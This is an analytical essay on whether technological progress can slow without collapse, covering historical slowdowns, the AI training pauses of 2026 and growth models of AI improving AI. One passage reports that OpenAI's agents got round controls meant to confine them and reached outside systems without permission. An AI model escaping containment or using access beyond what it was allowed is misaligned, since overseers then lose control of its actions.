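Mark Elvin's *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973) attributes China's technological stagnation to a "high-level equilibrium trap". Farming had become about as productive as it could be without industrial inputs such as chemical fertiliser. Population growth then absorbed the remaining surplus, which made labour cheap and wood, metal and land expensive. A machine that saved labour but used up metal was therefore a poor investment. Elvin's best example is a water-powered machine for spinning hemp, described in a book of 1313, that later dropped out of use.

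Justin Yifu Lin (1995) instead attributed China's loss of its technological lead to its civil service examinations. He argued that a country with many craftsmen had an advantage while inventions came from trial and error, but that once they came from deliberate experiment, the advantage passed to countries that trained people to experiment. China's examinations led its ablest young men to memorise the classics instead. Others point to the lack of competition between states in China. A European inventor or explorer turned away by one ruler could try another, as Columbus did, but when the Ming court ended its great voyages in the 1430s, no rival Chinese court could take them up.

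Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), doubts that China stagnated much. He argues that the Yangzi delta was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that England pulled ahead because of well-placed coal and the produce of the Americas. Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li (2018) reconstructed national income and found that output per head was lower under the Qing, China's last dynasty, than in the eleventh century. This supports the older view that China stagnated, though estimates of this kind rest on thin evidence.

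The Mongol conquest also complicates the case. It killed or displaced tens of millions of people in the thirteenth century, so one could argue that Song invention slowed because of violence, and that this was a kind of collapse. But when population and trade recovered under the Ming, invention did not return to its old pace. I. J. Good's successors would have to explain why machines could not fall into something like Elvin's trap. They could argue that the trap depended on scarce land and abundant labour, but a world with cheap machine labour might still be short of land, metal or energy.

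China is the best example of a broad slowdown that lasted for centuries under a functioning state. It is weaker evidence about a worldwide slowdown, because Europe kept inventing and technology as a whole kept advancing. The example does not show how long the slowdown might have lasted if China had been the only society.

### Lost tools in Tasmania

The people of Tasmania, whose simple technology Kremer used as evidence, had been isolated for some 10,000 years when Europeans arrived. They used about two dozen kinds of tool. Their ancestors had made bone points and eaten a lot of fish, but the archaeologist Rhys Jones found that both disappear from the sites he dug by about 3,500 years ago.

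Joseph Henrich (2004) proposed that the population was too small to keep difficult skills alive. In his model every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but a few, through luck or insight, turn out better. The average skill then changes in each generation by

b(ln N + 0.577) − a

where N is the number of people who learn from one another, a is how much a typical copy loses, and b is how widely the copies vary. A large N makes it more likely that somebody will beat the master. The skill holds steady when ln N equals a/b − 0.577. If a/b is 5, as it might be for an easy skill, that takes only 83 people. If a/b is 9, it takes about 4,550. Tasmania is usually thought to have had around 4,000 people, who could therefore have kept the first skill and slowly lost the second.

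Dwight Read (2006) replied that the Tasmanians' tools may have suited their needs. He argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' toolkits depends more on how harsh their environment is than on how many people there are. Others have suggested that giving up fish made sense when seals and shellfish supplied more food for the same effort. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) objected that the model depends on everyone copying the most skilled person, and that the evidence linking population to technology is weak and mixed.

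The evidence is mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten Pacific island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. In a computer experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013), players learned to make either a simple arrowhead or a complex net, and larger groups were less likely to lose the ability to make the net. Neither result shows what happened in Tasmania, but together they make Henrich's mechanism more believable than his critics allow.

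Technical skill can thus decline in a society that has not collapsed. But the conditions were extreme, because a few thousand people were completely isolated for 10,000 years. Henrich's process also depends on people copying each other imperfectly, so it would not apply to machines that copy their software exactly.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and by the end of that century Japanese armies had them in very large numbers. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how the Tokugawa shoguns, who had unified the country, then licensed gunmaking, bought fewer guns each decade and left warriors to fight with swords. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese firearms were much like those of two centuries earlier.

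Later historians have corrected much of this. David Howell (2009) describes villages full of guns, which farmers used against boar and deer. The shogunate restricted firearms without abolishing them, and soldiers had little use for better ones because the country was at peace. The events Perrin describes therefore owe more to weak demand than to a warrior class renouncing a weapon.

Weapons technology in Japan stood still for about 250 years while farming, silk-making and publishing advanced. This was possible because a single government controlled the whole country, and the sea and strict limits on foreign contact kept rivals away. Once foreign warships ended this isolation, Japan rearmed within a few decades.

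### Nuclear power after the 1970s

Construction began on more than 250 nuclear reactors worldwide in the 1970s and about 30 in the 1990s. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at roughly 17 per cent in the mid-1990s and has since fallen to about 9. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut its last three in 2023.

It is hard to say how much of this was restraint. American utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, many of them before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecasters had expected, and building costs were rising fast. Regulation raised those costs, so public caution contributed to the poor economics. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) found that costs rose steeply in the United States but fell in South Korea, which suggests the technology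 did not have to become so expensive.

The slowdown in nuclear power was limited to some countries. France built most of its reactors after 1973, and they came to supply about 70 per cent of its electricity. China is building many now. Global nuclear output in 2024 slightly exceeded the previous record, set in 2006.

J. Storrs Hall argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* that restraining nuclear power slowed technology in general. Energy use per person in the United States rose for generations, then levelled off in the 1970s, at about the time productivity growth slowed. Hall thinks that flying cars and much else needed cheap energy that never came. However, France built the reactors and its productivity growth still slowed, which counts against his argument.

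### Editing the human germline

Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it practical after 2012. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found policies on the subject in 96 countries. Of these countries, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none expressly allowed it.

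The ban on embryo editing is the closest of these cases to worldwide restraint, but it is narrow and recent. Doctors use the same gene-editing tool on patients' blood cells, and regulators approved the first such treatment, for sickle-cell disease, in 2023. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by screening embryos, so they lose little from the ban. In 2025 American start-ups announced that they would research embryo editing, which may test the ban.

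Vinge argued that outlawing an advance only lets someone else have it. These three cases suggest that he was right where the advance gives its owner a large and quick advantage over rivals. Restraint held in Japan while there were no rivals, in nuclear power where other fuels were cheaper, and in germline editing where almost nobody gains by defying it. Advanced AI is much harder to restrain because companies and governments expect to gain a great deal from it. But only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and they depend on chips that few factories can make, which makes restraint easier.

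### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked the AI field to prepare for slowing down in case that should prove necessary, according to the blogger thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, went further that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting, and that progress "will still seem fast". He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

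OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, after its AI agents got round the controls meant to confine them and reached outside systems without permission. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause in August, which Axios put at two weeks. The second began in September and ended on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said that stopping had come at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

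Anthropic followed on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the decision. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

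These decisions count against the strongest reading of Vinge's argument, that competition would always prevent any competitor from stopping. Two leading companies held back expensive work though no law required it. But a single six-week delay, about 1 per cent of a decade, pushes every later model back by six weeks without changing the rate of improvement.

The six-week delay overstates the lost work, because smaller-scale research continued at Anthropic and will make up for part of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical programmer's blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original starting date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the delay. The post does accept that there was some delay,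 since the company had also disclosed one to investors in October, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk.

Molecular biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February, agreed on safety rules and resumed their work. The first genetic engineering company opened in 1976, and two years later its scientists had made human insulin in bacteria. The pause made the research safer and perhaps more acceptable to the public, but there is little sign that it slowed the field for long. OpenAI's two pauses look similar so far.

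### From a pause to a speed limit

Anthropic's other measure could affect the rate itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The table shows how many generations of models could fit in a year if each had to wait for the one before.

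| Time needed to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 1 month | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 4.0 |

The 14-day rule hardly matters at a pace of one generation every six months. It would matter a great deal if AI systems learned to build their successors within days, because a fixed wait stops the generation time from shrinking towards zero, and Ord showed that singular growth requires it to shrink that way. The figures assume that work on the next model stops during the wait. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could carry on with the older model and Anthropic exempts work on safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* also reports that Amodei presents his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

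On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Sam Altman, who runs the company, said that these limits could rise as safety measures improve and as people become more capable. This would tie the growth of machine ability to the much slower growth of human ability. OpenAI has not yet put numbers on the limits, and Altman called the proposal a high-level idea.

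A company that stops alone mostly loses ground. A summary from Fudan University describes a proposal for laboratories in several countries to pause together, provided each could verify what the others were doing. That would need government involvement, and the American government was unwilling. In September, President Trump dismissed the calls for guardrails and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). He sees AI as a contest with China (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026), and Congress was too divided to act without him.

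By December, the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections had made a safety law more likely, according to The Business Times. The White House had also obtained a voluntary accord with the main companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed two deadlines on 3 December: an outside auditor by the end of the year and minimum internal controls by the end of January. Neither measure limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

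Supporters of a slowdown disagree about how long it would have to last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) answers that making the risks very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause research immediately and try to negotiate an international agreement. If negotiations failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

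A slowdown of that length would refute the claim that only collapse can slow technological change, though it would fall far short of the permanent, worldwide renunciation that Bostrom thinks a plateau would need. The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence that people could choose such a slowdown. They show that companies will accept a delay of some weeks when they can decide when it ends, but no company has yet had to wait while a rival caught up.

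## Models in which AI improves AI

A compulsory wait between AI models would matter most if AI systems did the research themselves, because the time between models could then become very short. Ray Solomonoff, one of the first researchers in artificial intelligence, worked out in 1985 where such a loop might lead. Ord retells the idea with round numbers. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI programs take over the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling the programs run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years:

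2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

In practice every round takes some time that faster thinking can't remove, such as the time to make and test a chip. Suppose no doubling can take less than three months.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Finished in month (no minimum) | Finished in month (3-month minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 48 |
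| 6 | 64 | 47.3 | 51 |

With no minimum, computer speed becomes infinite in month 48. If the minimum applies, the rate of improvement rises from 41 per cent a year to 1,500 per cent within three and a half years and then stays there, so computers keep getting 16 times faster every year but progress no longer accelerates.

The example also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but chip research has become steadily harder. If each doubling needs f times as much research as the one before, and the programs run twice as fast, then each doubling takes f/2 times as long as the last. At the rate at which chip research became harder after the early 1970s, f is about 1.15, and speed becomes infinite after 4.7 years instead of four. If f is exactly 2, every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential. Growth slows down only if f is above 2, which means that research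 becomes harder faster than the programs become better at doing it.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a fuller model, in which money buys a growing population of artificial computer scientists. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he assumed that the speed of this fall was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Let c be that number, counted in multiples of the existing human community, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending:

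c′ = Rx and x′/x = ac

The constant a is set so that x doubles every four years when c is 1. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and c reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

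Solomonoff did not believe that growth would actually become infinite. He thought the weak point was the assumption that the price of computing would keep falling, since for technologies not yet discovered he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. He compared the effect to a century of inventions, from relativity to large computers, all arriving in one year.

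The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar result in a different way in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. For example, one discovery might halve the work a program has to do, and another might double the number of components on a chip. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their own speed, speed becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec called the assumption that knowledge multiplies speed "surely too optimistic", because new ideas often make older ones obsolete instead of adding to them. When he weakened it, speed still became infinite at a finite date if it rose with the square of knowledge, but not if it rose only in proportion to knowledge.

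### The research equation

Economists usually study this feedback with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe human research:

Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ the speed at which it rises, L the number of researchers and δ a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers make discoveries only about 1.5 times as fast, because they get in one another's way or duplicate work. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

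Ȧ/A = δL^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in technology halves the growth that the same researchers can produce. With a fixed number of people, growth therefore keeps slowing indefinitely.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the technology it improves is its own efficiency, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do. The number of artificial researchers is then the amount of computing power C multiplied by A, so L = CA. A program that becomes ten times as efficient supplies ten times as many workers on the same chips. Substituting CA for L gives

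Ȧ = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and, after dividing by A again,

Ȧ/A = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

With computing power fixed, if λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows. Growth therefore accelerates only if the returns ratio, r = λ/β, is above 1. Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which equals 1 + β(r − 1) in the notation used here. The two numbers cross 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the returns ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.3.

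The table shows how much the ratio matters. In every row λ is 0.6, computing power is fixed and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Returns ratio r | β | Time for the 11th doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain | Infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 34 months | 17 years | never |
| 1 | 0.6 | 12 months | 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 6 months | 7.5 years | 15 years |
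| 2 | 0.3 | 1.5 months | 4.7 years | 5.3 years |

Growth with a ratio just above the threshold differs only modestly from growth with a ratio just below it for a long time. Only the ratio of 1.2 leads to infinity, but the first thousandfold gain takes 7.5 years at 1.2 and 17 years at 0.8.

Even with a ratio r below 1, the first artificial researchers could bring a jump in growth that then fades, like the one calculated earlier for chips. If computing power also keeps growing, growth in the equation stops declining and settles at a steady rate, with efficiency growing r/(1 − r) times as fast as computing power. With a ratio of 0.8 and computing power that doubles every two years, efficiency would double every six months, indefinitely. Machines would then have raised the rate of change, but the rate would not keep rising.

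The equation leaves out intelligence. Since A stands for efficiency, growth in A means more artificial researchers of the same quality, and Ord suggests "labour explosion" as a more precise name. He treats this as something like a lower bound, because an AI system could also work on making its successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that was more effective.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

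Research on AI has so far depended mainly on people, and their number has grown at a roughly constant rate. Under those conditions the research equation gives a simple way to estimate r. For the growth rate of A to hold steady, the gain from extra researchers must exactly offset the rising difficulty, which happens when

λ × growth of L = β × growth of A

so r equals the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort.

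Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI efficiency has doubled about 1.33 times a year, based mainly on the fall in computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The number of research staff at the leading companies doubled about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.07.

Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates covering several kinds of software. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, worked on two of them, one with Daniel Eth and one with Thomas Houlden. The others come from Ege Erdil and colleagues and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

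| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | particular fields of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
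| Tadepalli | language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five central values are above 1, which slightly favours acceleration. But four of the six ranges extend well below 1, and the same few people produced several of the estimates.

The inputs are also poor. Published figures for efficiency growth differ by a factor of about ten, and Tadepalli has to divide progress measured from April 2024 to November 2025 by staff growth measured mostly since late 2022. Counting staff also leaves out the computing power used in experiments. If computing power is essential to progress and has grown faster than staff, research effort has grown more than headcount, and the true ratio is lower.

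All these figures describe human researchers. Thousands of copies of one program might duplicate more work than thousands of people with different training, which would lower λ, but they might also coordinate far better, which would raise it.

### Efficiency and capability

The substitution L = CA implies that enough copies of a weak AI model can do anything a strong one can. Tadepalli objects that, by the same reasoning, enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power).

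In his model research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, and people must do the ones that AI can't. Rapid gains in efficiency alone would run into that remainder. If AI can do a share s of the tasks, then even infinitely fast AI can raise research output to at most

1 / (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the people could do by themselves. The number σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another.

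| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest output if tasks can't replace one another (σ = 0) | Highest output at the paper's central value (σ = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 134,000 times |

Gains in capability alone would fail for a different reason. If a company's chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers and it also employs 1,000 people, total research effort can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers. Teaching the AI to do more tasks only divides the same computing power among more of them.

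Sustained acceleration therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, which means that each must have a returns ratio above 1. The ratio of 1.07 above is for efficiency. For capability, Tadepalli uses the work of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The length of task that models complete with a 50 per cent success rate has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. The resulting ratio for capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

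He then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. In 49 per cent of them, both ratios were above 1. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the combinations, which is a more solid result. Growth accelerated without limit in none of the fifth of combinations where efficiency grew slowest, and in 85 per cent of the fifth where it grew fastest.

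The estimate for capability looks strong, but it extrapolates from 96 test tasks, the longest of which take a person about 16 hours, to research projects that take months. The model would count an AI that chose research directions better than any person only as more efficient, and it assumes that experiments need no computing power. If experiments do hold research back, acceleration could fail even with both ratios above 1.

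How close the efficiency ratio is to 1 matters more than the 49 per cent for the claim that only collapse could slow technological change. At the central estimate, a rule that lowered the ratio by about 6 per cent would end unlimited acceleration in the model. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because a gain in efficiency may be only better code. But a small, lasting drag from any source, including slightly underestimated difficulty, would have the same effect.

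### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the research equation, growth that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity. Kurzweil doubted that it could. In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec in 2003, which Ord reports, he said it was hard to explain how "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing" could come "from a finite world". He preferred the equation

Ȧ = kA log A

which makes A grow as the exponential of an exponential but leaves it finite at every date. One way to arrive at it is to suppose that A counts the researchers and that each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn from one another. The growth rate is then k log A. It doubles as A rises from a thousand to a million, and needs another millionfold rise, to a trillion, to double again.

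Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, also found that a slight change in assumptions would make Kurzweil's kind of growth become infinite in a finite time. Growth like Kurzweil's would then arise only rarely, by coincidence. Ord argues that it is the normal case once models account for the fact that AI does not improve continuously.

When AI is used to improve AI, progress comes in steps, because an improved system has to exist before it can help to build the next one. The length of one step is the generation time, and it can last months. Audio feedback also grows in steps, because the sound has to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone before the amplifier can make it louder again. At a distance of 30 metres, each of those steps lasts about a tenth of a second, which is too short for most listeners to notice.

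If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite, however large the gains become. Suppose that capability starts at 1 and that every six months a new generation adds the square of the existing level. Capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after two and a half years, 3,263,442. Under the equivalent continuous equation, it would reach infinity after six months.

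Conversely, if the generation time shrinks quickly enough, even small gains lead to infinity. Adding 1 in each round is enough if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to more than any finite amount.

The generation time must also approach zero fast enough for the total time to be finite. If successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total has no limit. The first 100 generations take about five years and the first million about 14. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years.

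A shrinking doubling time is not enough. In the example with squared gains, the doubling time for capability falls towards zero even though every generation still takes six months.

### From speed-up to levelling off

Some loops of improvement already take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the instructions and tools that surround it. But this leaves the underlying model unchanged, and Ord expects such gains to run out soon unless other parts improve as well. Better methods for training a model take months to try, and a new way of printing chips can take decades to develop. AI might shorten all of these greatly, but he finds it very unlikely that the time for a full round of improvement could come arbitrarily close to zero.

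If there is a minimum time between generations of AI, and each generation improves on the last by a similar percentage, growth would pass through several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the work, generations become shorter and the growth rate rises. Once generations reach their minimum length, AI improves at a steady exponential rate again, but a faster one. Eventually the possible improvements run out and progress levels off.

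The three-month minimum in the example at the start of this section produces the same steady phase. The levelling off could come well before any basic limit of physics. Ord points out that even the best possible neural network might be far less capable than another design on the same hardware, and that the available training data lack much of what an AI system would need to know in some fields. An AI improving itself might also become too complex to improve further.

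Ord considers this course plausible but does not predict when it would happen. If he is right, human-level machines would raise the rate of improvement, perhaps enormously, and the rate would keep rising for a while before levelling off without a collapse. The argument does not establish how long the speed-up would last or how high the steady rate would be. Even a rate only ten times the human one would bring a decade of progress every year, which Ord considers dangerous enough.

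### Chalmers's premise

Chalmers described this feedback before most of these models existed. His argument assumes that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent ..." (quoted in Thorstad). On this assumption, if people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, it can build another that is 10 per cent more intelligent again. After 25 generations, the newest machine is almost 11 times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

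This premise rules out the diminishing gains that Chalmers also considered, but it does not imply acceleration. If each generation takes a year, intelligence grows by 10 per cent a year for as long as the premise holds. The rate rises only if generations get shorter or the gain per generation gets larger.

Chalmers thought larger steps were likely. As evidence he cited Alan Turing, whose design abilities he considered only somewhat greater than an average person's, but who could design a computer when an average person could design nothing of importance.

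Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that the same would hold after many rounds of improvement. The example also confuses intelligence with skill in design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was, yet they did not design computers. And if we judge design skill by what a person designed, Turing's was more than slightly above average. These criticisms are convincing. They leave little evidence for Chalmers's premise, although they do not show that it is false.

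Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a more explicit model, in which the speed of improvement equals design effort divided by difficulty. In his fastest example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He assumed that design effort rises with the machine's intelligence, and that a fixed effort always brings the same percentage gain. The second assumption means a β of zero in the research equation. Bostrom based it on Moore's law, supposing that roughly constant effort had kept computers improving. As Thorstad objects, that effort rose steeply, so a β of zero is wrong for chips, and Bostrom's timings deserve little weight.

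### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad begins his general case by arguing that very fast growth rarely continues over many orders of magnitude, so anyone who predicts it needs unusually strong evidence. This is fair, but his target is the claim that machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Technological change could speed up for decades without that happening, so predicting such a speed-up requires less evidence. The claim that only collapse could stop the acceleration requires much more evidence, because it covers every later stage as well.

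He then argues that good ideas become harder to find. One cause is the growing mass of existing knowledge, which machines could handle better than people. But he thinks the main cause lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it.

The growth models already include this difficulty as β. Their results depend on whether it rises faster than the supply of artificial researchers. The chip industry had to double its research effort after about every five doublings of chip density, which corresponds to a returns ratio of about 5 if λ is 1. If denser chips meant proportionately more research, Thorstad's example of declining returns would be compatible with rapid acceleration.

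Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the models. A supporter can reply, as Tadepalli does, that a bottleneck may shrink as AI learns more tasks. That works as long as no essential input remains a bottleneck. Chip factories or long experiments might remain one, and the models that treat labour as the only changing input leave them out.

Limits on energy and materials, another of his objections, show that growth must end somewhere, but not how far away the end is.

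Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the quantities engineers improve. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

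Whether AI progress appears as a straight line on a chart depends partly on the scale. Elo chess ratings measure a player's strength on a logarithmic scale. Ord points out that a steady rise in Elo is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither measure is obviously the right one, so a chart of AI scores can't show whether the percentage growth rate of intelligence is rising.

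Changing the scale only partly answers the objection. If ten times the computing power always adds the same number of rating points, each further gain still takes ten times as much computing power as the last. One can avoid this problem by relying on the number of artificial researchers, because none of them then has to become more intelligent. But one must then assume that many ordinary researchers can replace a few excellent ones, the assumption that led Tadepalli to separate capability from efficiency.

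Thorstad shows that Chalmers and Bostrom did not establish their growth assumptions. His case that acceleration is improbable is weaker, because most of his objections concern quantities that researchers have since tried to measure and found to be close to the threshold for acceleration.

### Why the returns so far can't settle the matter

The complaint about Turing, that one point does not reveal a whole curve, also applies to the measured returns ratios. Suppose that r is 1.5 today and falls by 0.1 with every tenfold improvement in AI. The growth rate would rise until AI was 100,000 times better, after five tenfold improvements, and would then decline. Measuring r today would give 1.5 whether it was going to fall or stay constant. Likewise, a ratio below 1 today might rise later if researchers discovered a better way to build AI.

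Ord's mathematical argument is that whether growth reaches infinity depends on how A relates to its rate of change, Ȧ, over the whole range of A, and slow growth in one part can be offset by faster growth in another. A ratio above or below 1 is therefore evidence for or against an explosion, respectively, only to the extent that the ratio will stay similar at levels of A not yet reached.

Measurement adds a second difficulty, because very different futures can look alike at the start. Moravec's curve for a power of 1.01 reaches infinity in a finite time, while exponential growth, where Ȧ = A, does not. Yet when the exponential has grown 148-fold, Moravec's curve has grown 169-fold, and when the exponential has grown 22,000-fold, Moravec's curve has grown about 38,000-fold. Existing estimates of the growth of AI efficiency disagree by far more than that.

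A rising growth rate does not imply that a quantity will become infinite. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the rate went on rising by ten percentage points a month. The measure would be accelerating, but it would still be finite at every date.

Ord therefore recommends tracking how the returns change as AI improves, and how quickly and how far the generation time falls. He suggests governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the long first stage of training and the later stage in which models learn by attempting tasks with checkable answers.

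## Models of the whole economy after research is automated

An AI company can copy a better program to all its machines within hours. Most other technologies spread more slowly because people must first test a drug in patients, for example, or build a new kind of power station. Economists can use growth models to estimate how fast technology in general would advance if machines did the research.

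### Three centuries in ten years

The boldest estimate comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse. It covers the decade after AI systems first match the combined research effort of all human scientists. In the conservative scenario, a shortage of electric power has stopped training runs from growing, but better programs and more computers to run them still increase AI research effort fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

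MacAskill and Moorhouse apply Jones's research equation to total factor productivity. They take the values λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4 from Bloom and colleagues' work on the American economy. In their model, productivity rises about 50-fold in ten years. At 1.25 per cent a year, which they treat as the normal rate, the same rise would take more than 300 years.

An exact solution gives a somewhat lower figure. If effort grows fivefold every year and growth starts at 1.25 per cent, then after ten years

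A^2.4 = 1 + 0.03 × (5^7.5 − 1) / (0.75 × ln 5) ≈ 4,340

where A is productivity relative to its starting level and 0.03 is β times the starting growth rate. That makes A about 33, which is worth 280 years of normal progress. The choice of λ matters little, because β has to change with it to fit past growth. The decade is worth about 220 years if λ is 0.5 and 310 if it is 1.

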